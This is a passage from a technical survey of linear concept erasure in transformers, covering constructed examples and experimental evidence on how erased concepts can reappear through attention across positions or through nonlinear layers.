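| $z=+1$ | 0, 2, 2 | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | 0.47 |
| $z=-1$ | 0, −2, 2 | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 0.02 |

The output depends only on $z$, and a linear probe on it recovers the label perfectly.

Like the earlier example with two fair bits, this construction is a one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher. The sign $s$ is the key, and $sz$, at a different position, is the encrypted label. Decoding the label takes one multiplication, which attention performs whenever it compares a query vector with a key vector.

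Completely erasing a concept from every single vector can therefore leave the label fully recoverable from the sequence. Even a single-vector eraser proven to work against every nonlinear reader would leave these vectors unchanged, because they already meet its standard. To prevent recovery, an eraser would have to damage $s$ or $sz$, each of which is unrelated to the label on its own, so a guarantee for the sequence has to describe the positions jointly. Applying an eraser again at the start of the next layer would remove the linear trace of $z$ from the head's output, but the feed-forward layer after attention would already have used it.

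### Products of queries, keys and values

The theorem behind LEACE also applies to a head's output: the output guards the label exactly when its mean is the same in every class. Suppose every position is guarded, with mean vector $\mu_j$ at position $j$ in all classes. The mean output at position $i$, before the output matrix, is then

$$\mathbb E[o_i\mid Z=z]=W_V\sum_j\Big(\mathbb E[A_{ij}\mid Z=z]\,\mu_j+\operatorname{Cov}(A_{ij},h_j\mid Z=z)\Big).$$

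A guarded label can affect this mean in two ways. The average attention weights may differ between classes, which matters if positions have different mean vectors, or the way a position's weight varies with its content may differ. In the joint encoding above, only the average weights matter. The value at position 2 is always 1, and its average weight is 0.47 in one class and 0.02 in the other.

To see what the weights depend on, write the score as $s_{ij}=h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_Kh_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ and suppose that all scores are small. The softmax is then close to a straight line, and

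$$o_i\approx\frac1n\sum_jv_j+\frac1n\sum_j\left(s_{ij}-\bar s_i\right)v_j,$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score at position $i$. The first sum is a fixed linear combination, so it stays guarded. Each score in the second sum is a sum of products of a query entry and a key entry, and the head multiplies it by a value. The mean output therefore depends on averages of products of three activation entries: one from the query's position, one from a key's position and one from a value's position.

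Statisticians call such averages moments. The mean of an entry is a first moment, and the average product of three entries is a third moment. LEACE makes the first moments equal across classes but does not constrain the others. In the joint encoding, the relevant product is $sz\cdot s\cdot1=z$. When the value is constant, as it is there, the relevant moment is the second, the average product of one entry at each of two positions.

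The approximation is accurate only for small scores. With a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 2 in the joint encoding, the approximate gap between the two outputs is 0.0444 and the true gap is 0.0436. With a multiplier of 2, the approximate gap is 0.89 and the true gap is 0.45. At larger scores, the squared and higher terms of the exponential's series also matter, and they add products of five, seven and more entries.

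The softmax's denominator also mixes positions. The average score $\bar s_i$ includes keys from every position and multiplies every value, so the query, key and value in a product can come from three different positions. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent random signs and the three positions hold $(a,a)$, $(b,b)$ and $(abz,0)$, then any two of these vectors together are independent of $z$. But the same head as before, with a multiplier of 2, has an average output of −0.085 for $z=+1$ and +0.085 for $z=-1$. The leak is weak (a linear regression on the output has an R² of 0.03), but it exists, so making every pair of positions uninformative about $z$ is not enough in principle.

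*Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) writes out a network's attention scores as products of its inputs. In the second layer, the keys already contain the first layer's results, so these products contain three input entries. Depth gives a model access to higher moments in this way. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes self-attention as computing and combining weighted pairwise correlations between tokens. It lists tasks that simple self-attention networks provably cannot solve, such as parity and Match3, which requires finding three related tokens. These impossibility results concern solving a task on long inputs, so they do not rule out a partial leak like the one through the softmax's denominator.

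### What trained models do

The constructed examples prove that leakage is possible, but their weights were chosen to cause it, and training might never produce such weights. Several studies have looked in trained models for the properties these examples rely on: directions that change with context, copies at other positions, and information held in a match between positions. These studies did not test linear erasers, so their evidence concerns those properties and not the recovery of an erased concept.

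#### Directions that change sign

Pooled fitting fails when a model represents a concept differently at different points in a context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found an extreme form of this in Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer attached and trained a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers using the activation vector of the answer word. With no conversation beforehand, the regression separated them cleanly. After a prompt that announced "opposite day" and gave a few reversed answers, it classified factual answers as non-factual and non-factual answers as factual. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

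The regression might have been tracking the expected answer rather than factuality, so the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data. The resulting direction kept its sign under those prompts but still flipped in longer conversations. When they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, factual answers to questions on that topic fell on the non-factual side. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the sign switched depending on which side the model was playing.

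An eraser fitted on a mixture of such contexts would capture less covariance with the label than the individual contexts contain, though how much less is unclear. A regression trained on both normal and opposite-day prompts found a direction that worked for both, so the cancellation was incomplete. The flips were also selective. Answers to basic science questions kept their sign in the role-play conversations, science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, changed little.

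#### Copies at other positions

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the residual stream at a position often has subspaces set aside for information about other tokens. This is partly why they avoided the word "embedding", which suggests that a vector describes only its own token.

*TEA* (2026) relies on the same idea, although it removes concepts from text-to-image models by training the text encoder rather than by linear erasure. In a prompt that contains "nude", "woman" and "forest", the vectors for the other two words also hold information about "nude", because attention brings it there at every layer. This affects the words after "nude" in CLIP, a text encoder in which each position can use only earlier ones, and all the words in T5, which has no such restriction. TEA therefore trains the encoder at every position except padding. Training only at the words that name the concept did not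 make the encoder robust to leakage through the other positions, which also hold information about the concept.

However, not every position holds a copy of the concept. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied how the model Qwen3-8B repeats a name from its prompt, using 100 names in five sentence templates. They found that most of the surrounding words did not hold the name in their own vectors. The exceptions were phrases both true of the person and closely associated with them, such as "a physicist" for Einstein.

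The surrounding words still affected the answer. When the researchers stopped them from attending to the name, the model often failed to repeat it exactly, even though the position producing the answer could still attend to it. In two of the templates, many answers were wrong altogether, and that position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. Restoring its original attention weights brought back a correct name in almost every case. The surrounding vectors influenced how much attention the name received without containing the name themselves, so testing each vector for the concept would not detect their contribution.

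#### Information in a match between positions

The closest known parallel to the joint encoding is how language models track which facts belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a marker, called a binding ID, to the vectors for each name and each country. Alice and France have matching markers, and so do Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose marker matches hers.

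They tested this by switching the markers. Switching them on the countries alone cut accuracy on questions about the first person from 0.99 to 0.00, because the model now paired each person with the wrong country. Switching them on the names alone had the same effect. Switching both restored accuracy to 0.97. Using random vectors instead of the markers left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. The joint encoding behaves the same way. Flipping the sign at only position 2 or only position 3 reverses the decoded label, and flipping both leaves it unchanged.

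Moving the vectors to different positions barely changed the answers, so the model was matching content rather than position. Both this matching and the joint encoding require attention weights that depend on content.

The parallel is limited because the experiments show which information the model uses to answer, but not that each vector is statistically independent of the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

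*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces such a match through queries, keys and values. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses markers for the order in which things appear, and copies them to both the word for the drink and the end of the prompt. The copy at the end of the prompt becomes part of a query, and the copy at the drink becomes part of a key. When they match, attention copies the value stored at the drink to the end of the prompt.

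Replacing the vector at the end of the prompt with one from another story, in which the correct answer was tea, had different effects at different layers. In layers 34 to 52, it changed the answer from coffee to beer, the other drink in the original story. The transplanted vector therefore held a pointer to a place in the story, not yet the name of a drink. After layer 56, the replacement changed the answer to tea, because by then the vector held the name of the drink. This is an example, in a trained model, of the product of query, key and value from the moment account.

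Real models mix this kind of matching with plain copying. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups of related items, a marker for a group's place in the list controlled retrieval only near the start and end. In the middle, the marker accounted for about 20% of the behaviour of the model the paper examined most closely. The models also retrieved an item through the item paired with it, or through a direct pointer to the item. A simple model combining all three routes matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement.

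Some of these routes depend on a single vector that holds information about a whole group. An eraser fitted at that position for the right label could remove that label's linear trace there, but in a pure joint encoding there could be nothing for it to remove. How much of a concept is encoded in each way has to be measured, and may differ between concepts in the same model.

This uncertainty affects how to interpret erasure experiments. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) treat the accuracy lost after token-by-token erasure as a lower bound on how much a model relies on a concept, because later attention layers can still combine the tokens nonlinearly.

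## Measurements of erased concepts returning in later layers

An experimenter can test whether an erased concept returns by erasing it from the vectors at one layer, running the rest of the network, and training a new linear probe on each later layer. If a later probe predicts the concept better than the best constant guess, the concept is linearly readable again, but the score does not show how it returned. A feed-forward layer may have decoded nonlinear traces that the eraser left in the same vector, or attention may have rebuilt the concept from other positions, as in the constructed examples.

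Blocking attention between positions after the edit would distinguish between these explanations, because any remaining recovery would have to come from the same position. None of the erasure experiments described here included this step, so what they show about attention depends on which computations ran between the eraser and the probe.

### Part of speech in BERT

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which erases a property from a model's vectors and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In the same paper, they tested whether an erased property returns in later layers. They removed the property from one layer of BERT with INLP, ran the remaining layers, and trained a new probe on each. They did this only for the four properties that INLP could remove without deleting too many directions: coarse part of speech, named entities, phrase starts, and phrase ends.

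When BERT could see all the words, probes on later layers could still largely recover coarse part of speech after it was erased in any of the first seven layers. Their accuracy was only 5.72 to 12.69 points lower than on the unedited model. Accuracy on the unedited model was above 80% at every layer, so accuracy after erasure must have stayed above 67%, compared with 31.76% for the best constant guess. Erasure in the second part of the network lowered accuracy more, by 16.57 to 46.39 points, possibly because fewer layers remained to rebuild the property.

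In the masked setting, a mask token replaces the probed word, and BERT has to infer the word from its context. The pattern was reversed here, with part of speech much harder to recover after erasure in the lower layers than after erasure in the upper ones. After erasure at the second layer, probes on the later layers scored only between 32.7% and 42.1%.

The strong recovery with visible words could have occurred without information from other positions. The vector for "surgeon" identifies the word as well as its part of speech, and erasing part of speech may leave the word's identity intact. A feed-forward layer could then use that identity to recompute that "surgeon" is a noun. Attention may also have helped by bringing in information from neighbouring words or from the special tokens, which the researchers left unedited. The experiment cannot separate the two contributions.

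A masked position is a better test of attention because it has no word of its own, so any part-of-speech information there must come from other positions. By the second layer, only two attention steps have been able to bring that information in. Later layers mostly did not restore the property at masked positions. If they had, attention would have been the likely source.

This is weak evidence against recovery through attention, because the eraser apparently edited the neighbouring words too, and attention would have needed those words to rebuild the property. INLP also deletes many directions (240 of 768 for masked words at the final layer), so it may have destroyed other information that the later layers needed. Elazar and colleagues describe no random-direction control for the recovery test, although they used one for word prediction.

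Erasing a property hurt BERT's word predictions most at roughly the depths where the property did not come back. With visible words, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 40.99 points. With masked words, the drop was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) made it clearer how much of such damage comes from INLP itself by repeating the word-prediction test with two gentler erasers, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection takes the difference between each class's mean vector and the mean of all other classes, and deletes those directions in a single step. Both erasers delete at most one direction per class, while INLP deleted 240 for coarse part of speech and 765 for fine part of speech. The table gives word prediction accuracy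 with visible words, which was 94.12% before any edit. The random columns show the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

| Eraser | Coarse part of speech erased | Random directions | Fine part of speech erased | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 72.95% | 90.21% | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Mean projection | 86.87% | 94.05% | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| LEACE | 90.18% | 93.95% | 70.96% | 94.01% |

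For fine part of speech, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its result is no evidence that BERT uses the property. LEACE did far more damage than its random control, which is much better evidence that BERT does. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels to the LEACE-edited vectors and trained a new output layer, accuracy rose above 96% for every property they tested, so LEACE had destroyed little else that the task needed.

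The LEACE experiments on BERT erased properties only from its final vectors and did not repeat the earlier test for recovery in later layers, so it is unknown how well BERT would restore part of speech after LEACE. LEACE leaves much more of each vector intact than INLP does, which would give later layers more information from which to recover the property. The INLP figures therefore probably understate how well they could recover it after LEACE.

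### Spatial extent in AION-1

The AION-1 experiment tests whether a concept returns after LEACE erases it. Zhang and colleagues studied how the model predicts redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion, which indicates the galaxy's distance. They first confirmed that a galaxy's spatial extent matters for this task. When they replaced every galaxy image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556.

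They fitted the eraser on one averaged vector per galaxy, using about 54,000 galaxies. For a label that is a single number, LEACE removes one direction:

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\beta^\top(x-\mu)}{\beta^\top\sigma}\,\sigma,\qquad \beta=\Sigma^{-1}\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the averaged vectors, $\sigma$ is their covariance with spatial extent, and $\beta$ holds the weights of a linear regression that predicts spatial extent. During the model's run, they applied $r$ to the vector at each of the 585 positions. Because $r$ is affine, averaging the edited vectors gives the same result as editing the average:

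$$\frac1n\sum_j r(h_j)=r\Big(\frac1n\sum_j h_j\Big).$$

The certificate therefore holds for the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not constrain the individual vectors.

They then trained new linear probes at every later stage and tested them on 13,551 held-out galaxies. As a control, they fitted a second eraser to randomly shuffled labels, which also removed one direction, but not the one for spatial extent. The table gives R² at selected stages for probes on the averaged vectors.

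| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to block 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| After block 1 attention | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Output of block 1 (edit made here) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2 attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
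| Output of block 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The control eraser barely affected spatial extent, which stayed at 0.902 right after the edit. The fall to zero was therefore specific to the direction LEACE removed.

Erasing spatial extent initially lowered the redshift probe's score by 0.105. One attention step later the drop was only 0.006, but it grew through the remaining blocks to 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial extent readable at the end does not fully replace what they erased. Later blocks improved the redshift information less than they did in the unedited model, even though a linear probe could read spatial extent almost as well as before. The control removes the same number of directions but may not change the activations by the same amount, so general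 disruption may explain some of the difference.

No feed-forward layer operated between the edit and the first new probe, so a feed-forward layer cannot have restored the concept. There are several ways spatial extent could have become linearly readable again:

- It may have remained linearly readable at individual positions and cancelled out only in the average, as in the examples of pooled fitting.
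- The attention weights may have varied from galaxy to galaxy in a way that depended on spatial extent.
- If the block normalises its input, that step may have made traces readable at each position before attention combined anything.

Any recovery through normalisation would occur at the same position, so the experiment does not fully isolate leakage between positions. It does come closer than the BERT experiment, because it excludes the feed-forward layer.

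Several positions probably also contribute because spatial extent compares the light near a galaxy's centre with the light further out, and different image patches hold these. Removing one direction from each patch's vector probably leaves most of the information about that patch's brightness, which attention could use to make the comparison again. In the unedited model, the attention step in block 1 raised the R² for spatial extent from 0.577 to 0.892, so a single step can build much of this concept.

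Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the mechanism because their probes measure only whether spatial extent is decodable, not whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. Probing individual positions after the edit and running block 2 with fixed attention weights would help determine which happened.

Even within one layer, block 1, all twelve attention heads held some linear information about spatial extent. A probe on the best head alone gave an R² of 0.767, and a probe on the other eleven together gave 0.771. Deleting the best head's output changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies, from the most compact to the most extended.

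### Jet class in the Particle Transformer

Neeraj and Sarkar applied an eraser before and after pooling in the Particle Transformer, a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Each position holds one particle. Eight attention blocks update a vector of 128 numbers per particle, and two class-attention blocks then combine all the particles into a single jet vector. Only a normalisation step and a linear classifier follow, and the classifier chooses among ten types of jet. The unedited model correctly classified 74.6% of 50,000 held-out simulated jets.

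The researchers used LEACE to erase the true jet type, which the model is supposed to predict. Erasing it from the jet vector cut accuracy from 74.6% to 9.4%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. When they instead erased it from every particle's vector, just before the class-attention blocks, accuracy fell by only 19.7 percentage points, to about 55%, although a new linear probe after this edit was right only 15.1% of the time.

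Both edits removed nine directions. The edit to the jet vector was followed by little more than a linear classifier, which is the kind of classifier LEACE guards against. The edit to the particles was followed by two nonlinear attention blocks, which could still combine the vectors. The comparison shows that linear erasure at each position leaves a great deal of information that the rest of the network can use, though it does not show how much of this came from combining particles and how much from nonlinear processing of each one.

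The jet type may also never have been linearly represented at individual particles. A single particle could belong to many types of jet, and the types often differ in how their particles are arranged. In that case, the class-attention blocks formed the concept for the first time rather than restoring what the eraser had deleted, but the erasure still failed to hide the jet type.

The jets' varying size weakens the guarantee further. If the fit gave each particle equal weight, large jets counted for more than small ones. Let $n$ be the number of particles in a jet and $\bar h$ the average of their vectors. Pooled erasure then makes the ratio

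$$\frac{\mathbb E[n\,\bar h\mid Z=z]}{\mathbb E[n\mid Z=z]}$$

equal for all types $z$. That does not make $\mathbb E[\bar h\mid Z=z]$ equal if $n$ and $\bar h$ are correlated within a type. Unlike in AION-1, where every galaxy has 585 positions, even a plain average over a jet's particles could therefore reveal its type to a linear probe.

Other concepts showed the same pattern in milder form. Erasing jet mass, for example, caused a loss of 0.268 at the jet vector and 0.163 at the particles. For all physical quantities with losses reported at both places, the loss at the particles was 41% to 64% of the loss at the jet vector.

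#### The failed control

Neeraj and Sarkar nevertheless make no claims from the edits to the particles, because a negative control failed there. They compared each erasure with 999 random erasures of the same number of directions. The control was to erase a jet's azimuth, its angle around the particle beam. Rotating the whole jet around the beam does not change the model's inputs, so erasing azimuth should do no more damage than random erasure, but it did more when they edited the particles.

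The control passed at the jet vector, where erasing azimuth reduced performance by 0.063, within the range of the random erasures (average 0.053). It failed at the particle vectors, where erasing azimuth reduced performance by 0.070, more than any of the 999 random erasures (average 0.035), even though a linear probe found no information about azimuth in those vectors. The researchers could not establish the cause. They had decided beforehand that a failed control would rule out claims at that layer, so they made none.

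The 0.197 is therefore a measured loss without a reliable baseline. If edits at this layer cause damage unrelated to the erased concept, 0.197 overstates the effect of losing the jet type, and the true contrast with 0.652 is larger. But this is only a guess, because nobody knows why the control failed.

A second experiment at the same layer passed its controls. Neeraj and Sarkar trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into many features of which only a few are active at once, and deleted groups of features aligned with a particular quantity. Deleting the features aligned with the number of particles in a jet reduced accuracy less than deleting comparable random groups, whereas erasing that number from the jet vector had reduced it by 0.144. One possible explanation, which they mention but did not test, is that the model counts the particles only while pooling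 them. If so, there may be little for an eraser to remove before the pooling, since the count is a property of the whole jet.

### Evidence of concepts spread over positions

Attention can restore a concept only if the context holds the necessary information, either in one position or in a combination of positions. Several studies of language models are relevant to this, although none used an eraser.

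The clearest case of assembly from parts comes from spelling. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), researchers gave models text split into single characters instead of the usual word pieces, so that no token identified a whole word. The models' hidden states still came to represent the original words. To test how, the researchers blocked attention among the characters of each word and left all other attention unchanged. They found that exchange between those characters matters in the early layers. The erasure experiments did not include this kind of intervention.

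*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) studies concepts that a prompt tells the model to avoid. Llama-3.1-8B received instructions such as "Do not mention white bear" before a request to describe an arctic environment. The model complied, but linear probes could still detect the forbidden concept in its activations. Across 17 concepts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.919 with one averaged vector per prompt and 0.860 with only the vector at the last position.

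The difference was larger when they compared prompts that forbade a concept with prompts that left it out. At the last position, the probes' scores for the forbidden concept rose by at most 0.278, at layer 3, and the increase faded in deeper layers. In the average, the scores rose by up to 0.632 and stayed high through nearly the whole network. A check on the last position alone would therefore have missed much of what the context contained.

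The average includes the words "white bear", so part of this result follows directly from the prompt. The result does not mean that the concept had spread to positions unrelated to it. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested instructions that described the concept without naming it, such as a ban on alluding to a large white mammal in arctic regions. The probes still detected the concept, but the average included the describing words too. Averaging can also reduce noise, which would make a probe more accurate even if each position held the same information.

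The study of how Qwen3-8B copies names shows that not every position holds a copy of the name. To test whether the surrounding words stored the name, He and colleagues stopped the position that produces the answer from attending to the name, but let it attend to everything else. Almost all answers were then the wrong name or not a name at all.

The surrounding words could indirectly influence copying even when they could attend to the name in only two of the 36 layers. Compared with blocking their access to the name at every layer, restoring it in two layers substantially improved exact copying. This held at three different depths, and the effect was strongest at layers 5 and 6. If other concepts behave similarly, an eraser at a middle layer may act after the concept has influenced the rest of the context, and an eraser at an early layer leaves many later layers in which the concept can move.

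### No direct test in a recent language model

A limited search found no study that applies a linear eraser across the positions of a recent language model at one layer and then probes later layers for the erased concept. The closest experiments either test for the concept only right after the edit or use a different kind of edit.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erased the direction that distinguishes a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Adversarial projection lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.479 in Llama-3B and from 0.918 to 0.498 in Mistral-7B, with similar results in three other models. After 32 rounds of INLP, probes still scored between 0.58 and 0.75. The probes were tested on the edited vectors, so these scores measure erasure only at that point and not what a later layer could recover.

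*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports a similar check of LEACE on language-model activations, using separate data to fit the eraser, train the probe and test it. After the erasure, a new linear probe could read less from the held-out vectors. The paper describes this as reduced linear access rather than an absence of information. The experiment did not include generating responses after the erasure.

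The paper also explains why a softer edit would fail even this check. Its main subject is a filter that shrinks some directions of the activation vectors without deleting any. Suppose such a filter changes a vector $h$ to $h'=m+A(h-m)$, where $A$ is invertible and $m$ is fixed. A new probe can then recover any linear score $w^\top h+b$ from $h'$ by using the weights $A^{-\top}w$ and adjusting the constant, so a concept that was linearly readable before the edit is still linearly readable immediately after it.

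*LIBERTy* tests LEACE on models including Qwen2.5-1.5B, but applies the eraser to vectors averaged over the whole input. Belrose and colleagues edited language models at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing, so there was no unedited later layer in which to measure whether the concept returned.

A direct test seems feasible with existing tools. For a sequence label, the experimenter could use fixed-template prompts, so that each position plays the same role in every input, and fit a separate eraser at each position after normalisation. A probe placed before the feed-forward layer would then detect any linear recovery due to attention alone.

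An experimenter could test whether the recovery needs other positions by repeating the run with attention between positions removed. A suitable technique, used by He and colleagues, sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. If the concept returned in the normal run but not in the restricted one, its return would depend on information from other positions.

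## Nonlinear recovery from a single erased vector

If an erased concept becomes readable again even when no position can attend to another, the information must have survived in the erased vector itself. This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, which guarantees equal class means but nothing else about how the classes are distributed.

### Equal means, unequal spreads

Suppose a vector has a single entry $x$ and there are two equally common classes. In both, $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 1 in the first class and 2 in the second. The covariance between $x$ and the label is zero, so $x$ is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing.

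But values far from zero are more likely to come from the second class. The best rule puts its cut-off where the two densities are equal:

$$e^{-x^2/2}=\tfrac12\,e^{-x^2/8}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x^2=\tfrac{8\ln 2}{3},\quad |x|\approx1.36.$$

About 83% of the first class lies inside this cut-off and about 50% of the second class lies outside it, so the rule is right about 66% of the time.

A feed-forward layer can compute $|x|$ by adding the outputs of just two units, $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$. The mean of $|x|$ is 0.80 in the first class and 1.60 in the second, so a linear probe on the layer's output can predict the label.

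Activation vectors have hundreds of entries, and a classifier can combine small differences in spread across them. With ten independent entries like $x$, the best rule compares the sum of their squares with 18.5 and is right about 93% of the time. LEACE would change nothing here, whereas QLEACE would make the class covariances equal.

### Leaks through a classifier's decisions

In fairness applications, the erased vector often goes to a linear classifier for some other task, such as deciding whom to interview. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines whether a second classifier, given only the first one's decisions, can recover the erased attribute.

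*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a guarantee for classifiers with two possible outputs. Suppose that no linear classifier that answers yes or no with a fixed level of confidence can extract more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ of information about the attribute from the vector. Then a second classifier of this type can extract less than $\varepsilon$ from the yes-or-no decisions of any linear classifier. The second classifier can only keep the decision, reverse it or ignore it, so the two together are equivalent to a single linear classifier on the vector, which the assumption already covers.

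A version for accuracy is easier to interpret. Suppose the attribute's two values are equally common and no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above one half. Then for any linear classifier that answers "yes" or "no", the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes" plus the gap between their rates of "no" is at most $4\varepsilon$. These gaps are equal, so with $\varepsilon=0.02$, an employer's linear classifier could invite at most 4 percentage points more of one group than of the other.

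LEACE does not guarantee the assumption behind either version. Suppose the vectors form four equally common clusters, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for women and at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) for men. Both class means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But a linear classifier that answers "yes" when $x_1+x_2>1$ selects only the cluster at (1, 1), which contains only women. Treating "yes" as "woman" and "no" as "man" gives the correct gender 75% of the time.

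A classifier with four outputs can leak the attribute completely, as in the quadrant example mentioned earlier. Its four weight vectors point towards the four clusters:

$$\theta_1=(1,1),\quad\theta_2=(-1,1),\quad\theta_3=(-1,-1),\quad\theta_4=(1,-1).$$

For a vector at (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier outputs class 1. It also outputs the correct quadrant for the other clusters. A second linear classifier then assigns "woman" to outputs 1 and 3 and "man" to outputs 2 and 4, and is always right. The paper extends this construction to any arrangement in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute.

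The researchers tested both cases on BERT's vectors for biographies, after removing gender with adversarial projection. Linear classifiers could then predict gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. For 15 pairs of professions, the decisions of ordinary two-class profession classifiers revealed very little about gender.

They then trained a multiclass classifier together with a gender classifier that used its outputs, optimizing the first to make gender as easy as possible to predict. Four to eight outputs were enough to recover gender perfectly. Because the multiclass classifier no longer predicted professions, this result shows what an attacker could do but does not measure how much gender information an ordinary multiclass profession classifier leaks.

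### Training a model around an eraser

Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) using DINOv2, an image transformer. They trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water. Because the background perfectly predicted the answer, training strongly favored continuing to use it. They applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 while training all the network's parameters.

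After training, the class means for the two backgrounds were equal at layer 9, as LEACE requires. A newly trained linear probe there had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The two classes had the same centre but spread out in different directions around it. Within the next two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

Fel and colleagues say that the background moved from the means into the covariances. But LEACE would also have preserved any covariance difference that existed before the training, so the final probes do not show how much of it was new. The researchers attribute the recovery over the next two layers to a nonlinear layer that computes products of its inputs, but the two layers also contain attention, which could have brought in information from other positions.

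#### How a nonlinear layer hides and restores a concept

To study nonlinear recovery on its own, Fel and colleagues analysed small networks without attention. They found that a layer of ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, is enough to produce a nonlinear copy of its inputs that a linear eraser does not remove.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Let $a=\pm2$ be a feature the network should use and $b=\pm1$ the unwanted one, each set by an independent coin flip. The first unit computes $\max(a+b,0)$ and the second computes $\max(b-a,0)$.

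| $a$ | $b$ | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum equals $2+b$, so a linear probe can read $b$ from it. LEACE sets the sum to its average, 2, and leaves the difference unchanged. The difference is ±3 when $b=1$ and ±1 when $b=-1$, so the classes have equal means and unequal spreads, as in the opening example. Another ReLU layer can compute the absolute value of the difference, which is 3 or 1, so a linear probe can read $b$ again.

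In the small network that Fel and colleagues trained, a nonlinear probe could recover the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.98 immediately after the first erasure. Continued training strengthened the nonlinear encoding that was already present, and the next layer learned to use it.

The result depended on how often they refitted the eraser. With at least 20 training steps between refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the unwanted feature, which a linear probe could read with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. A fresh erasure then cut the network's accuracy to about 0.50. With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe's R² stayed at or below 0.014, but a nonlinear probe's reached 0.99. Accuracy after a fresh erasure was 0.80, above the 0.652 maximum possible without the feature, so the network was still using it even though a linear probe would have indicated successful erasure. These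 figures come from a single random seed.

The network could use the nonlinear code only because it had a nonlinear layer after the eraser. When the researchers removed that layer and refitted the eraser every 10 steps, the network's accuracy fell to 0.50, even though a nonlinear probe could still read the feature with an R² of 0.93.

#### Refitting without a strong shortcut

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, also refitted LEACE during training, and their attackers learned almost nothing from the erased vectors. Their network compresses a face photograph into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy channel to a receiver, which predicts whether the person is smiling. The researchers wanted to hide whether the person is male. They fitted separate erasers for smiling and non-smiling faces and updated them every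 five passes through the training data.

Refitting the eraser raised accuracy on the smiling task to 0.863, from 0.607 when the eraser was fitted only once, after training. This is probably because the rest of the network could adapt to the edited vectors. But refitting made linear erasure slightly weaker. A linear probe for the hidden attribute scored 0.538 with refitting and 0.502 without it.

A nonlinear attacker identified the hidden attribute with an accuracy of 0.548, below the 0.580 that someone could reach by knowing only whether the person was smiling. But accuracy was also below that baseline, at 0.569, for a plain encoder with no privacy mechanism, so the result is not evidence that refitting LEACE prevents a nonlinear code. In an ablation, Eid and colleagues measured 0.553 both for the full system and with every privacy term switched off, so LEACE added no measurable protection.

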